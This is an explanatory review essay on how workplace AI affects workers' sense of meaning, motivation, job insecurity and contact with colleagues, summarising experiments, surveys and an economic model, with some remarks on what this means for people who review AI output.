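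The stories from students who confirmed the AI's choices may have been weaker because the AI's plots were dull. The students used ChatGPT 3.5, a very old model by the standards of 2026, and those who could only accept or reject its plots had no good way to improve them. The weaker stories therefore don't necessarily show a failure of review, even though confirming is the arrangement most like a reviewer's job. Hosanagar and Ahn also accept that confirming might suit routine tasks that nobody finds satisfying anyway.

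### Reviewing work with an AI label

Many reviewers start with a draft that AI has already written, rather than handing the task over themselves. *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) tested whether just knowing that an AI made something affects how people feel about judging it. The researchers asked 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands to help choose a slogan for a campaign encouraging people to drink more water. Everyone rated the same three slogans, but the researchers told a random half that a marketing professional had written them and the other half that AI software had.

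The AI label made the task feel less meaningful by 0.07 SD, a very small effect. The effect on effort was larger. At the end, participants could suggest a slogan of their own, and about 26% did. The AI label lowered that share by 3.4 percentage points, or 13%, mostly because of the Dutch participants. Nikolova and colleagues point out that an earlier study by Abel and Johnson found the opposite, with an AI label increasing effort on a follow-up reading task, possibly because the reading task involved continuing set work, while the slogan task required a new idea.

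Participants who thought the slogans came from AI rated them as less creative and less persuasive than the other group did. They may have been stricter without being better at spotting errors (in signal detection terms, a change of criterion without a gain in sensitivity). The experiment can't show whether this happened, because the slogans included no planted errors. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* also cautions that the task was short and that nobody worked directly with an AI.

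### Does AI take over the enjoyable tasks?

If AI mostly drafted things that people disliked writing, the loss of ownership might not matter much. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, examined which tasks AI is likely to affect. They had 202 US workers rate 171 tasks from their own occupations on 33 questions, such as how creative a task was, how much freedom it gave them and whether it helped them build relationships. They then had a language model, GPT-4o, rate 10,131 tasks on the same questions, answering as a worker in each occupation.

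A patent-based index measured exposure, meaning how likely it is that AI could do a task or greatly speed it up. Among tasks that people mainly do on a computer, the more exposed ones scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom. The less exposed ones scored higher on emotional awareness, in-person contact, relationships and social connection. An art director's first page layouts are exposed, for example, while counselling a student through personal problems is much less so.

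This finding challenges the common hope that AI will take the chores and leave people the interesting work. But the ratings behind it come mostly from a language model. On a five-point scale, the model's ratings differed from human workers' ratings by 1.1 points on average, only slightly more than the workers differed from one another. The researchers counted any statistically significant difference of at least 0.1 points between tasks more and less exposed to AI as a finding. Averaging thousands of ratings removes random disagreement, but it would not remove a bias that runs through all the model's ratings, such as a tendency to assume that creative work makes people happy.

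Ranjit and colleagues checked the model's ratings in several ways. Agreement among raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.63 to 0.74 when they added the model as an extra rater. But shuffling the model's ratings so that they no longer matched the tasks still produced almost three-quarters of that improvement. Only the small remainder is evidence that the model's ratings reflected the specific tasks. A more reassuring check used only the workers' own ratings and reproduced six of the seven differences. The exception was creativity, so the claim that AI reaches creative tasks first depends on the model's ratings, while the results on happiness and freedom have some support from workers' ratings.

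A task can also be exposed to AI without anyone using AI for it. Patents show what inventors hoped to automate, but an art director may keep drawing layouts because that is the part of the job they value. Ranjit and colleagues note that managers and vendors, rather than workers, usually decide whether to use AI for a task, and they warn of "mass demoralization". They collected data on which tasks AI could affect, but did not measure workers' morale before and after AI affected those tasks.

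MIT has disowned the paper behind a much-quoted figure that seems to supply that missing evidence. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which an MIT doctoral student posted online in November 2024, claimed that 82% of scientists in a materials laboratory became less satisfied with their work after an AI took over much of the work of generating ideas. After an internal review, MIT stated in *Assuring an accurate research record* (16 May 2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked the site hosting the paper to mark it as withdrawn.

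The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the student had acknowledged in a footnote, added that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussion. MIT did not explain what was wrong with the data, citing student privacy laws. Neither the 82% figure nor MIT's decision is therefore evidence of whether AI made scientists unhappy.

### Programmers, waiters and doctors

People find meaning in different parts of their jobs, so having AI write the draft may remove the best part of one job and barely affect another. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, interviewed eight IT workers, eight restaurant workers and eight doctors in early 2024 about how they expected AI to change their work.

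The IT workers were optimistic about the work itself. All eight expected to face new and harder problems, and seven expected to keep their autonomy or gain more. Only two of the eight expected less credit for their work. The paper's summary overstates this as a general expectation of less recognition, because the researchers counted a split between "no change" and "worse" as a decline.

Seven of the eight doctors thought their work would stay meaningful because they would still be treating patients, though half expected less credit. One explained that doctors earn respect by remembering small details about a patient that others missed. If an AI reminds every doctor of the same detail, the patient benefits but nobody stands out for remembering it. The restaurant workers mostly found meaning in meeting people, which they did not expect AI to change. All eight thought their social standing would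 rise because others would see that they could work with AI.

These were guesses about the future, many of them from people with little experience of AI. Only two of the restaurant workers had tried ChatGPT. The IT workers used AI every day, but in early 2024 that meant assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, and they still had to assemble the work themselves. Their optimism may not apply to programmers whose AI agents now write and test whole features.

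### When the AI is good and speaks first

The same researchers studied how an AI's behaviour affects the person in charge. For *The New Social Image*, they filmed four versions of a team meeting in which an AI system called TAI sat on the table in front of the team lead. It gave either good or poor advice, and either spoke only when asked or kept offering its opinion. Fifty people watched all four videos. Half of them answered questions from the team lead's point of view, and their average ratings were:

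| TAI's behaviour | Confidence in own ability (out of 7) | Accountability (out of 7) | Motivating potential (out of 125) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor advice, when asked | 4.55 | 5.41 | 46.0 |
| Poor advice, unasked | 3.87 | 5.45 | 43.9 |
| Good advice, when asked | 5.79 | 5.72 | 50.2 |
| Good advice, unasked | 4.21 | 4.53 | 21.5 |

Motivating potential is a standard score for how motivating a job is likely to be. It is the average of three ratings (skill variety, whether the job involves a whole piece of work, and how much it matters to others) multiplied by the ratings for autonomy and feedback. Multiplying makes changes look larger. When the competent TAI began to speak unasked, the five ratings fell by 16% to 34%, but the score fell by 57%.

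Competence alone did no harm from the team lead's point of view. A competent TAI that gave advice only when asked scored highest in all three columns. When it gave equally good advice unasked, viewers thought the team lead had become "TAI's assistant". An incompetent TAI that gave unasked advice did less damage to the job. Viewers' comments suggest this was because the team lead still had a leader's work to do in correcting it.

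The accountability column is the most relevant to oversight. Viewers felt least accountable in the lead's place when the AI both performed well and took the initiative, which is roughly what a firm wants from an AI agent. If real supervisors react the same way, they would feel less responsible just as errors became rare and hard to spot. But the viewers were imagining themselves in a staged meeting, and part of what they disliked was being interrupted. The result may not hold for an agent that takes the initiative quietly in the background.

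### People who care more about the result

*The New Social Image* describes a study by Kobiella and colleagues in which some participants felt more ownership with AI, because it built on their ideas and extended what they could do. Others felt that the work had become too easy to count as an achievement. The reactions may differ partly because people want different things from their work. Some engineers at the AI company Anthropic told interviewers that they cared more about what their code did than about writing it. People with that preference can be glad to have AI write the draft, but those who enjoy the craft lose part of their reason for doing the job.

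*Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026), a conference poster on 408 participants, found that using AI for a task reduced meaning and ownership, but that the effect was weaker among people with high job satisfaction. People who like their jobs may still find meaning in the rest of their work.

Studies of whole populations, several of which Nikolova and colleagues review, mostly find small effects or none. Giuntella and colleagues (2025) found that people in occupations more exposed to AI were generally no less satisfied with their jobs or lives, although working directly with AI was associated with slightly lower well-being. Bryson and colleagues (2026) found no link in Finland between how intensively people used AI and their job satisfaction, and heavier users were slightly more engaged in their work. In an experiment by Noy and Zhang (2023), access to ChatGPT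 raised job satisfaction, but the gain was gone two weeks later.

These results don't fit well with a large, general loss of morale. They fit better with the experiments on how people use AI, because measures of exposure or intensity group people who paste in an AI's text with people who use it to test ideas. Those two groups had very different experiences in Lee's experiment, so an average across both could easily be close to zero.

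## Keeping a job that a machine could do

A translator who never uses AI may still know that software could produce a similar text in seconds. The translation is still as useful to the client, but the translator can no longer believe that the client would have struggled without them. In *Replaceable but Employed*, Gans (2026) argues that this knowledge alone can make work less meaningful, even if the worker's tasks and output stay the same.

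### Usefulness and personal contribution

Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, models workers who value both producing something useful and knowing that the result depends on their own contribution. If a machine could do the task, their work is just as useful, but the result depends less on them.

SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026) explains that Gans measures this contribution against a "perceived fallback", the value the worker believes would exist without them. Before the machine, the fallback might be a less skilled colleague's work, or nothing. Once the worker believes a machine could do the job, the fallback becomes whatever the machine could produce. Because the fallback depends on the worker's belief, a machine can do this damage before any firm uses it, but only if workers have heard of it.

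A simplified version shows how this works. The equation and numbers are illustrations and do not come from Gans's paper. Let M be the meaning that a worker gets from an hour's work, in dollars of pay that the worker would give up for it:

M = a × V + b × (V − F)

The meaning a worker gets from a job can be written as M = aV + b(V − F). V is the value of the work, F is what the worker thinks it would be worth without them, and a and b are how much the worker cares about usefulness and about personal contribution. Suppose V is $100 an hour, a is 0.1 and b is 0.2. If F is $40 an hour, M is 10 + 12, or $22 an hour. If the worker then sees a machine that could produce $90 an hour of the same work, F rises to $90 and M falls to 10 + 2, or $12 an hour, even though the job hasn't changed.

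If the worker thinks the machine would do the task better, F exceeds V and the contribution term becomes negative. SmarterArticles reports that in Gans's model, a once meaningful task can become so unpleasant that the firm would rather automate it than an otherwise identical task that was never meaningful.

### Who bears the loss

Meaning partly substitutes for pay, because people accept lower wages for work they care about. Suppose a worker could move to another job worth $60 an hour to them, counting both pay and meaning. To keep the worker, the firm has to match that total. Before there is a machine that could do the job, the work's meaning is worth $22 an hour to the worker, so a wage of $38 is enough. Afterwards the meaning is worth only $12, and the firm has to pay $48. The worker still gets $60 in total, so the firm bears the whole loss.

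Wages may not rise that far. Looking for another job is difficult and risky, so people may stay even when their work has become worse. If the wage rises by only $4, the firm bears $4 of the loss and the worker bears $6. In both cases the work has lost $10 of meaning, and the pay rise only changes who bears that loss.

### Why a developer can profit from a harmful machine

Suppose an outside company develops the machine and wants to license it to the firm. The machine produces $90 of output and costs $30 to run, leaving $60. The firm currently makes $62 from the worker ($100 of output minus the $38 wage), so it has no reason to pay for a licence. A public demonstration of the machine gives the firm a reason, because it makes the worker more expensive to keep. The table assumes that wages adjust fully.

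| What the worker believes | Meaning | Wage | Firm's gain from the worker | Most the firm would pay for a licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine could do the job (F = $40) | $22 | $38 | $62 | $0 |
| A machine might do it (F = $65) | $17 | $43 | $57 | $3 |
| A machine could do it (F = $90) | $12 | $48 | $52 | $8 |

If development costs the equivalent of $3 an hour, the developer can profit by up to $5 an hour. The firm ends up $10 an hour worse off than before the demonstration, whether it keeps the worker or licenses the machine at the highest price. Even if the worker leaves for the other job and loses nothing, the developer, firm and worker together are $5 an hour worse off.

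Gans calls this loss a "meaning externality", meaning a loss that falls on people other than those who cause it. In this example, a firm would not build the machine for its own use because it would bear the loss itself. The outside developer would not bear the loss, so it lacks that reason not to build.

Publicity and quality therefore have different effects. Improving the machine would produce something, but the machine is the same in the last two rows of the table. The licence is worth $5 more in the last row only because the developer has convinced the worker more thoroughly.

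These results depend on the machine being slightly worse value than the worker. If the machine were worth $80 after running costs instead of $60, replacing the worker would leave everyone $15 better off in total, even after the loss of meaning and the cost of development. The outcome also changes if wages adjust slowly. If the wage rose by only $4, the firm would pay at most $2 for the licence, which would not cover the developer's costs. The worker would keep the job but bear most of the loss.

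### Do people think this way about their work?

Gans's theoretical paper shows what would follow if workers cared about their own contribution in this way, but it does not measure how many do.

Survey evidence supports part of the assumption. *What is Work For?* (2026) found that most workers are attached to their jobs for reasons other than money, and that neither pay nor occupation clearly predicts who is. One-third had what the paper calls intrinsic motivation, meaning their work gave them a sense of purpose, learning or a feeling of contributing to society. Another 17% valued their jobs for recognition and prestige. The survey covered 8,234 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, according to SmarterArticles, which credits it to the researcher Julian Jacobs. One in five would not leave their jobs even for a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary.

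Those answers do not separate usefulness from personal contribution. A nurse who feels that nursing contributes to society may still feel that way after learning that a machine could do part of it. Higher wages also may not make up for lost meaning for everyone, since some of the people who would refuse 120% of their salary might refuse any realistic sum.

Most workers also know that their employer could replace them with another person. A teacher who believes that another good teacher would take over her class already expects her students to do well without her, so a machine of similar quality would barely change how much difference she thinks she makes. The loss should therefore be largest among people with rare skills, who had good reason to think that nobody else could do their work.

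A direct test would show some workers an AI doing their own task, then have everyone continue without it. The experiments by Wu and colleagues came close. Participants lost motivation when they returned to working alone after using ChatGPT. But because they had used the AI themselves, the loss could equally have come from the second task feeling dull by comparison. The European robot study, which SmarterArticles says Gans cites as support, has a similar problem, since it counted robots that firms had already installed.

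It is also debatable whether all the lost meaning should count as harm. According to SmarterArticles, Gans acknowledges that the model counts meaning based on beliefs that an honest demonstration might correct. Learning the truth may hurt a translator who wrongly thought nobody else could do the work, but it could also help them choose what to learn next. The simplified example gives that information no value.

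*Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) makes the competing prediction that AI can lower wages. In its model, employers cannot write effort beyond the minimum into a contract, so they have to pay extra to encourage it. AI makes all work easier, but it eases merely satisfactory work the most, so it costs more to encourage people to exceed the minimum. Some firms then replace well-paid, high-effort jobs with low-paid, low-effort ones, even when the well-paid jobs would create more value overall.

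Reviewing an AI's work seems to fit that description well. When the AI is nearly always right, a reviewer who approves everything appears to do satisfactory work on most days, and the employer would have to pay for careful reading that it can rarely observe.

Reviewers are also unusual in that the alternative to their work is the AI's unchecked output. If an agent produces 500 outputs with 10 errors and the reviewer catches 8, the reviewer contributes those 8 corrections. If a better agent makes only one error, the reviewer can correct at most one. That correction could still matter enormously if the error would have injured a patient, but the reviewer would spend far longer without visibly making a difference. If Gans is right, improving the AI could make reviewers' work feel less meaningful unless they can see how much their rare catches matter. Gans does not model oversight, so this is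 an extension of the theory.

### Fear of losing the job

The worker in Gans's model loses a sense of meaning but may keep the job. Many real workers are less sure of keeping their jobs, and this insecurity can lower morale even among people who find their work as meaningful as ever. In the UK study by Soffia and colleagues, exposure to AI software was associated with both more meaningful work and greater job insecurity.

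Gallup surveyed nationally representative samples of employed US adults in four waves between 2023 and early 2026. Makridis reports in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* that people who used AI daily or several times a week were more than twice as likely to fear losing their jobs within five years as those who used it a few times a month or year. In most waves, about 3% to 4% of all workers thought it very likely that new technology would eliminate their jobs. The gap between frequent and less frequent users was widest in 2024, at 6.7 percentage points.

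People who are familiar with AI may see more clearly how much of their job it can do. But people in the occupations most exposed to AI probably also use it more, and that exposure could itself give them more reason to worry. Gallup found greater fear in occupations where generative AI can do more of the tasks, and this difference began to widen in early 2026.

Workers who felt respected, or felt that their organisation cared about their well-being, worried less about losing their jobs. The difference was concentrated among frequent AI users. The link between frequent use and fear was 6.8 points weaker among workers who gave the highest rating for respect than among those who gave lower ratings. For feeling that the organisation cared, it was 11.1 points weaker. Both figures exceed the 6.7-point gap, probably because they use a broader measure of fear that includes people who think losing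 their job is only "somewhat" likely. In early 2026, about 19% of workers thought it was at least "somewhat" likely.

Makridis treats these ratings as evidence that good management reduces fear. That is plausible, but the survey measured how workers felt about their employer, not what managers did. Workers who start to suspect that redundancies are coming may also stop believing that their employer cares.

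Gallup surveyed some workers more than once, so Makridis could compare each worker's answers when they did and did not expect to lose their job. When workers thought job loss was at least somewhat likely, their engagement was 0.20 SD lower, their job satisfaction was 0.19 SD lower and their burnout was 0.18 SD higher. They were also 4.1 percentage points more likely to be actively looking for another job.

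Comparing people with themselves over time rules out fixed differences, such as a gloomy personality, but not events that change both fear and engagement. A hiring freeze could make a worker more fearful and less engaged, even if the fear did not cause the drop in engagement.

Fear can therefore matter a great deal to the people who feel it and still hardly change average engagement. If frequent AI use made an extra 10% of users afraid, and that fear lowered their engagement by 0.20 SD, average engagement among frequent users would fall by only 0.02 SD, a drop few surveys could detect.

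People may also react to fear by working harder. SmarterArticles describes a November 2026 paper in the journal *Frontiers in Public Health* whose researchers twice surveyed people working in information and communication technology. Those who saw a greater risk that AI would displace them were more burned out, which the researchers attributed to "defensive workaholism". The link was strongest among people who found their work most meaningful. Surveying workers twice can help show whether the fear came before the burnout, but not whether it caused it.

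Reviewers who responded like this might not become careless, at least at first. A reviewer who wants to look indispensable could flag more outputs, which would raise both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. Exhaustion could later make the same person worse at telling good outputs from bad. These are predictions, since neither survey measured how well anyone checked an AI's work.

### Germany and Finland

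Results from other large surveys are less worrying. *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (Giuntella, Konig and Stella, 2025) followed German workers between 2000 and 2020 and found no sizeable harm from AI to their well-being or mental health. Their health and satisfaction with it may even have improved, possibly because jobs became less physically demanding.

Giuntella, König and Stella used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how two groups change over time. If workers in occupations exposed to AI and workers in other occupations had been on similar paths before AI spread, a later divergence is evidence of an effect. In the 2023 working-paper version of *Artificial Intelligence and Workers’ Well-being*, they classified people by their first occupation. This prevents people who change occupation because of AI from distorting the comparison. But it also puts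 some people in the wrong group, such as a former bank clerk who now runs a café, and these errors tend to make a real effect look smaller.

The German data also end two years before ChatGPT's release, so they are of little use for understanding AI that writes, programs or acts as an agent.

*AI and Worker Well-Being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) found no systematic link between personal use of AI and job satisfaction in a representative 2023 survey of 5,742 employees in Finland. Engagement, measured with three statements about enthusiasm, absorption and energy, was highest among those who said AI was an essential part of their work.

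Only 585 respondents used AI themselves, and only 99 said it was "totally true" that AI was essential to their work. Bryson and colleagues warn that such small numbers could hide a link. The difference in satisfaction between users and everyone else has a margin of error of about ±0.09 SD, which rises to about ±0.20 SD for the group of 99. The survey could therefore rule out a large fall in satisfaction, but not one of 0.05 SD.

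Finnish workers also reacted differently from Gallup's Americans. *AI Has a Neutral or Even Positive Association...*, a brief on the same survey by the research institute Etla, found no broad evidence that people who used AI were more afraid of technology's effects on their work. Workers' fear that technology would replace their contribution hardly changed between 2018 and 2023. Bryson and colleagues used official records to follow people from the 2018 survey and found that those who had feared replacement were no more likely than others to change occupation, return to education or leave work.

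They suggest that trust in institutions and generous social security protect Finns from the fear and its effects. This fits Gallup's finding that supported workers worry less, but a study of one country cannot test the explanation. The American survey also ran until early 2026, when AI could do much more, and it asked about losing a job within five years rather than having one's contribution replaced.

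Another Finnish survey, by the trade union confederation SAK, sounds much less positive. Only 20% of respondents who had used AI at work said it had made their work more interesting, and 23% said it had improved the quality of their work. Both results can be right because SAK asked respondents to judge AI's effect directly, whereas Bryson and colleagues compared the engagement of users and non-users. People who were enthusiastic about their work before AI arrived could raise the users' average without believing that AI had improved anything.

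Fear of losing one's job also doesn't clearly explain the small declines in well-being that some surveys find. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, which used data from more than 8,000 employees in 27 European countries, found slightly lower life satisfaction and financial security among people more exposed to AI at work. It tested whether a sense of threat explained the link and found no support for this. Its measure of exposure also included software that allocates tasks and tracks workers, so some of the harm may come from algorithmic management.

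### Why experiments and surveys can disagree

The experiments on AI drafts found immediate losses of motivation, ownership and meaning, while these surveys mostly found small effects or none. One reason is that people often choose whether to use AI. Those who expect to enjoy it are likely to start first, and employers may give it to people who already have good jobs. If AI lowered satisfaction by 0.1 SD but its users would otherwise have been 0.1 SD more satisfied than non-users, a survey would find no difference. Bryson and colleagues adjusted for many factors, including occupation, education and health, and in further checks for past earnings and employment, but they acknowledge that unmeasured differences may remain. Random assignment removes this problem, but it also puts people in the AI group who would never have chosen to use it, so an experiment can overstate the harm to those who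 would.

The boredom that Wu and colleagues found in their experiments may fade once workers get used to switching between AI and solo work, just as the gain in job satisfaction in Noy and Zhang's experiment had disappeared after two weeks. Other harms could take longer to appear. A worker may need months to notice that they no longer get interesting assignments, or to become exhausted from trying to look indispensable.

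Another difference is that participants in an experiment answer questions about the task they have just finished, while survey respondents answer questions about their whole job. US workers who use generative AI spend roughly 14% of their working time using it, if they work about as many hours as other people. This estimate divides generative AI's share of all US working hours by the share of workers who use it, both from the tracker that Nordqvist describes. If those hours became 10% less meaningful and the rest of the day stayed the same, the average for a user's whole job would fall by about 1.4%. The effect would be much larger for a programmer who supervises agents all day.

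Opposite effects among moderate and heavy users can also cancel out in an overall result. Bryson and colleagues describe studies of reviews on Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers, in which moderate exposure to AI was associated with higher satisfaction than low or very high exposure. A straight line fitted to such results could be nearly flat. The pattern is uncertain because Glassdoor's reviewers choose to post and the studies mostly inferred exposure from a person's occupation or firm. Engagement in the Finnish results did not follow this pattern and was highest among the heaviest users. But hardly anyone in Finland in 2023 supervised AI agents as a job, so an average for all AI users there cannot show how that job affects people.

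## Less contact with colleagues

Nikolova and Cnossen's study found that relatedness was the need most closely linked to meaningful work. An AI assistant that reduces people's contact with colleagues could therefore lower morale even if it makes their tasks more interesting.

Workers can end up talking to colleagues less when they take their questions to an AI assistant instead. Someone who asks a colleague for help interrupts them, risks looking incompetent and may feel they owe a favour. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how people weigh these drawbacks against the value of the help. An AI assistant removes most of them. Axios' *AI is making the workplace lonelier* (2025) quotes a communications executive who likes Google's Gemini as "the colleague with no drama" because it is always available, whatever the time zone, and doesn't gossip about silly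 questions.

When people ask a colleague a question, the two may also chat and learn what the other is working on, and the more experienced one may explain why the obvious solution fails. If they ask an AI instead, they miss out on the colleague's help, the small talk and the mentoring. But colleagues who spend their days answering questions gain time for their own work.

### Loneliness before ChatGPT

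The best-known evidence predates today's assistants. *No Person Is an Island* (Tang, Koopman and colleagues, 2023) reports four studies conducted in 2021 and 2022, when most workplace AI was specialised. The systems in these studies helped engineers design and test biomedical equipment, matched buyers with properties and forecast company finances.

| Participants | Comparison | Difference in loneliness, in rating points | Did lonelier people drink more? |
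|---|---|---|---|
| 166 engineers, Taiwan | Heavier and lighter users of AI | +0.28 per point of AI use | Yes |
| 120 property consultants, Indonesia | Three days using AI as much as possible, or not at all | +2.10 | No clear link |
| 214 working adults, United States | An online business simulation, with or without AI | +0.53 | Yes, but only intentions |
| 294 technology company staff, Malaysia | Three days using AI as much as possible, or not at all | +0.70 | Yes |

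In the Taiwanese study, engineers reported their AI use in the first week and their loneliness in the second. In the third, a coworker rated how much each engineer helped others, and a relative at home reported on the engineer's drinking and sleep. In the Indonesian and Malaysian companies, researchers randomly assigned people to use AI or avoid it, which makes these two studies better evidence of cause. In Indonesia, 126 consultants started the study and 120 finished. Lonelier people slept worse in all three workplaces, and lonelier Americans expected to sleep badly that night.

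These results do not support the common explanation that AI makes people lonely by replacing their colleagues. Engineers who used AI more had about as much contact with coworkers as those who used it less (a correlation of −0.03), and the Indonesian consultants told to use AI had no less contact than those told to avoid it. In the American simulation, people advised an imaginary lemonade stand either alone or with a talking AI, so neither group had human colleagues for the AI to replace. Tang and colleagues argue that people react to an AI partly as they would to a coworker, but feel deprived of company because it gives them none of a coworker's smiles or approval. They acknowledge that they cannot fully separate this effect from missing human colleagues.

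The evidence is also weak for the paper's more hopeful finding, that AI users help their colleagues more. People who worked more with AI felt a stronger need for company, and people with a stronger need for company helped more. But the correlation between AI use and helping was only 0.10 in Taiwan and 0.12 in Indonesia, so AI users did not clearly help more overall in either place.

The results on drinking are inconsistent. In Indonesia, relatives reported more drinking among consultants who used AI, but the analysis could not link the drinking to loneliness. In Malaysia, where staff reported their own drinking, the analysis did find that link.

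The Indonesian effect on loneliness is about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large for three days of using familiar software. Both groups had already worked with AI for almost two years on average, so the experiment compared unusually heavy use with sudden withdrawal, and participants knew which they had been told to do. The researchers did not preregister any of the studies (publish their plans in advance), so they had more freedom to choose among analyses. The effect also varied greatly between people. In Malaysia, loneliness rose by 1.12 points among staff who tended to worry about being abandoned. Among those who rarely did, it rose by only 0.27 points, which could be chance.

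### Contact since the arrival of AI assistants

Modern assistants can hold a conversation, so they might provide some of the company that the older systems did not. But early evidence from outside work is discouraging. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, describes a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which suggests that chatting with a bot can be pleasant and still leave people lonelier.

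Assistants can also answer almost any question, so they are much more likely than a property-matching system to replace a colleague's help. Chow and colleagues tested this with 248 knowledge workers, who each judged about ten imagined work situations. Participants were less inclined to ask a colleague for help after doing a task with AI than after doing it without AI, especially when the task was brainstorming. The effect was stronger among participants who did not manage others.

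People were more willing to ask for help when AI was used in a shared workspace that colleagues could see. This suggests that making AI use visible is an easy remedy, but visibility can also hurt a person's reputation. Chow and colleagues also cite research by the software company Atlassian in which employees were less willing to recommend a colleague who disclosed using AI, even when the quality of the work was the same.

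Those answers are about intentions. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on behaviour. Microsoft and 66 large firms randomly gave half of 7,137 workers access to Copilot, an assistant built into the company's email, document and meeting software, for six months between September 2023 and October 2024. Regular use cut the time people spent on email by 3.6 hours a week, or 31%, but did not significantly change their time in meetings.

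People who spend less time on email may still have as much contact with colleagues, because Copilot summarises long threads and drafts replies, which could let them have the same exchanges in less time. The researchers did not see what anyone wrote, so they could not check this. The typical participant also had only one close coworker with access to Copilot, so most colleagues were still communicating as before. The experiment shows that an early assistant did not greatly reduce meetings, but not whether people asked each other fewer questions.

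In a field study, *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), developers turned to AI sooner than to teammates but tended to find their teammates' feedback more helpful. They may have been saving harder questions for people. In interviews for *A Preliminary Study on the Impact of AI in the Creativity* (2026), one developer reported feeling isolated by working only with AI, while some teams had begun to write prompts together and bring AI into their group discussions.

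### Anthropic's own staff

Anthropic, which sells the AI model Claude, gives a more detailed account of these changes in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). It surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Claude had become the first place they took questions that once went to colleagues. One employee sent 80% to 90% of their questions to Claude.

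The same employee was also asking far more questions than before, so that figure does not mean colleagues received 80% to 90% fewer. Someone who asks five times as many questions and sends 80% of them to Claude still asks colleagues as many as before. Another employee did report depending on their team 80% less, but called the remaining 20% "crucial". About half of those who discussed collaboration said it had not changed in their team.

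Mentoring changed more clearly. A senior engineer was sad to get fewer questions from junior staff, but thought they were getting better answers and learning faster. If that is right, the change helped the juniors learn, and the main loss was to relationships and the senior engineer's enjoyment of the job.

Feelings about the craft were just as mixed. One engineer who had programmed for 25 years called the change "the end of an era" because feeling competent at programming was central to their satisfaction. Another missed becoming absorbed in rewriting code but would gladly give that up to get more done. On average, respondents said they would not have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves. That is better for morale than if AI took only the pleasant parts, as some fear. Some respondents also worried about losing the skills they need to supervise Claude.

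Anthropic is an unusual workplace because many of its staff are early adopters with access to the latest models and a financial interest in their success. The answers were not anonymous, so staff may have exaggerated the benefits of AI, which makes their complaints about having less contact with colleagues somewhat more believable. But the researchers interviewed the first 53 people to respond, who may have had stronger opinions than their colleagues, and Anthropic says the findings probably do not generalise to other organisations.

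### When working with AI feels better than working alone

An experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble suggests the opposite. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026) describes one-day online workshops, held in mid-2024, where 791 of the company's professionals developed ideas for new products. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI based on GPT-4. The table shows how participants' emotions changed during the task, relative to the change among those who worked alone without AI.

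| Way of working | Enthusiasm, energy and excitement | Anxiety, frustration and distress |
|---|---|---|
| With a colleague | +0.27 SD | +0.14 SD (could be chance) |
| With AI | +0.46 SD | −0.23 SD |
| With a colleague and AI | +0.64 SD | −0.24 SD |

People working alone with AI felt at least as good as people working with a colleague. The paper concludes that AI can provide some of the emotional benefits of teamwork. People working with both AI and a colleague had the largest rise in positive emotions, so the results don't support replacing the colleague.

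These results are also compatible with the loneliness that Tang and colleagues found, because the Procter & Gamble study measured excitement but not loneliness. Its participants had enrolled partly to learn about AI, and they spent a day using a new tool on a stimulating problem, which is very different from months of routine work. As in the experiments on AI drafts, people may enjoy a task on the day and notice only later what is missing.

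For *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) recorded what people say to an AI partner. They paid 2,234 people in the United States to spend 40 minutes making advertisements with either a stranger or an AI agent, which could chat, edit text and choose images. They didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had, but about 95% of those paired with the agent guessed correctly.

People paired with the AI sent 56% more messages than people in human pairs, and a larger share concerned the task. They told the AI what image to make or which part to work on. Human pairs apologised for delays, chatted about coffee and discussed which colour would look better. The share of social and emotional messages was 23% higher in human pairs.

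People still seem to be sociable with an AI partner. They wrote so much more that they probably sent about a quarter more social and emotional messages in total. Some of these may have been only brief praise for the agent's work, since a language model sorted the messages and its "emotional" category included attitudes to the task.

In human pairs, people who sent a larger share of social messages also produced more advertisements, but with an AI partner, a larger share went with poorer advertisements. Ju and Aral did not randomly assign how people talked, so this does not prove that the chat caused the difference. But if workers find that small talk with an AI wastes time, they have a reason to drop it, and the remaining conversation will do little to replace a colleague's company.

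Neither experiment measured relatedness. *Human-AI interaction in the workplace* (Corgnet, Fumagalli and Rezaei, 2025) is a trial that would measure it in 900 people, who would each design a book cover with either another participant or ChatGPT. The researchers predict that people will feel less connected to an AI partner but find the collaboration more focused on the task, and that these two effects will influence enjoyment in opposite directions. The trial's registry entry contains no results and gives an end date of January 2029.

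### Colleagues as a second pair of eyes

Contact with colleagues matters for oversight because much checking is informal. A reviewer who is unsure about an AI's output may ask a colleague nearby whether it looks right. Suppose the reviewer alone catches 80% of errors and shows a colleague half of all outputs, and the colleague spots 60% of the missed errors in that half. Together they would catch 86% of errors on average. If the reviewer stops asking, the rate falls back to 80%, even though the firm's formal procedures haven't changed.

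These numbers are illustrative, and the real benefit could be larger or smaller. A reviewer who half-suspects an error will probably show that output to the colleague, which makes the second check more useful than a check of an output chosen at random. But a reviewer who misses an error completely has no reason to ask. The colleague also adds less if both trust the same persuasive explanation from the AI.

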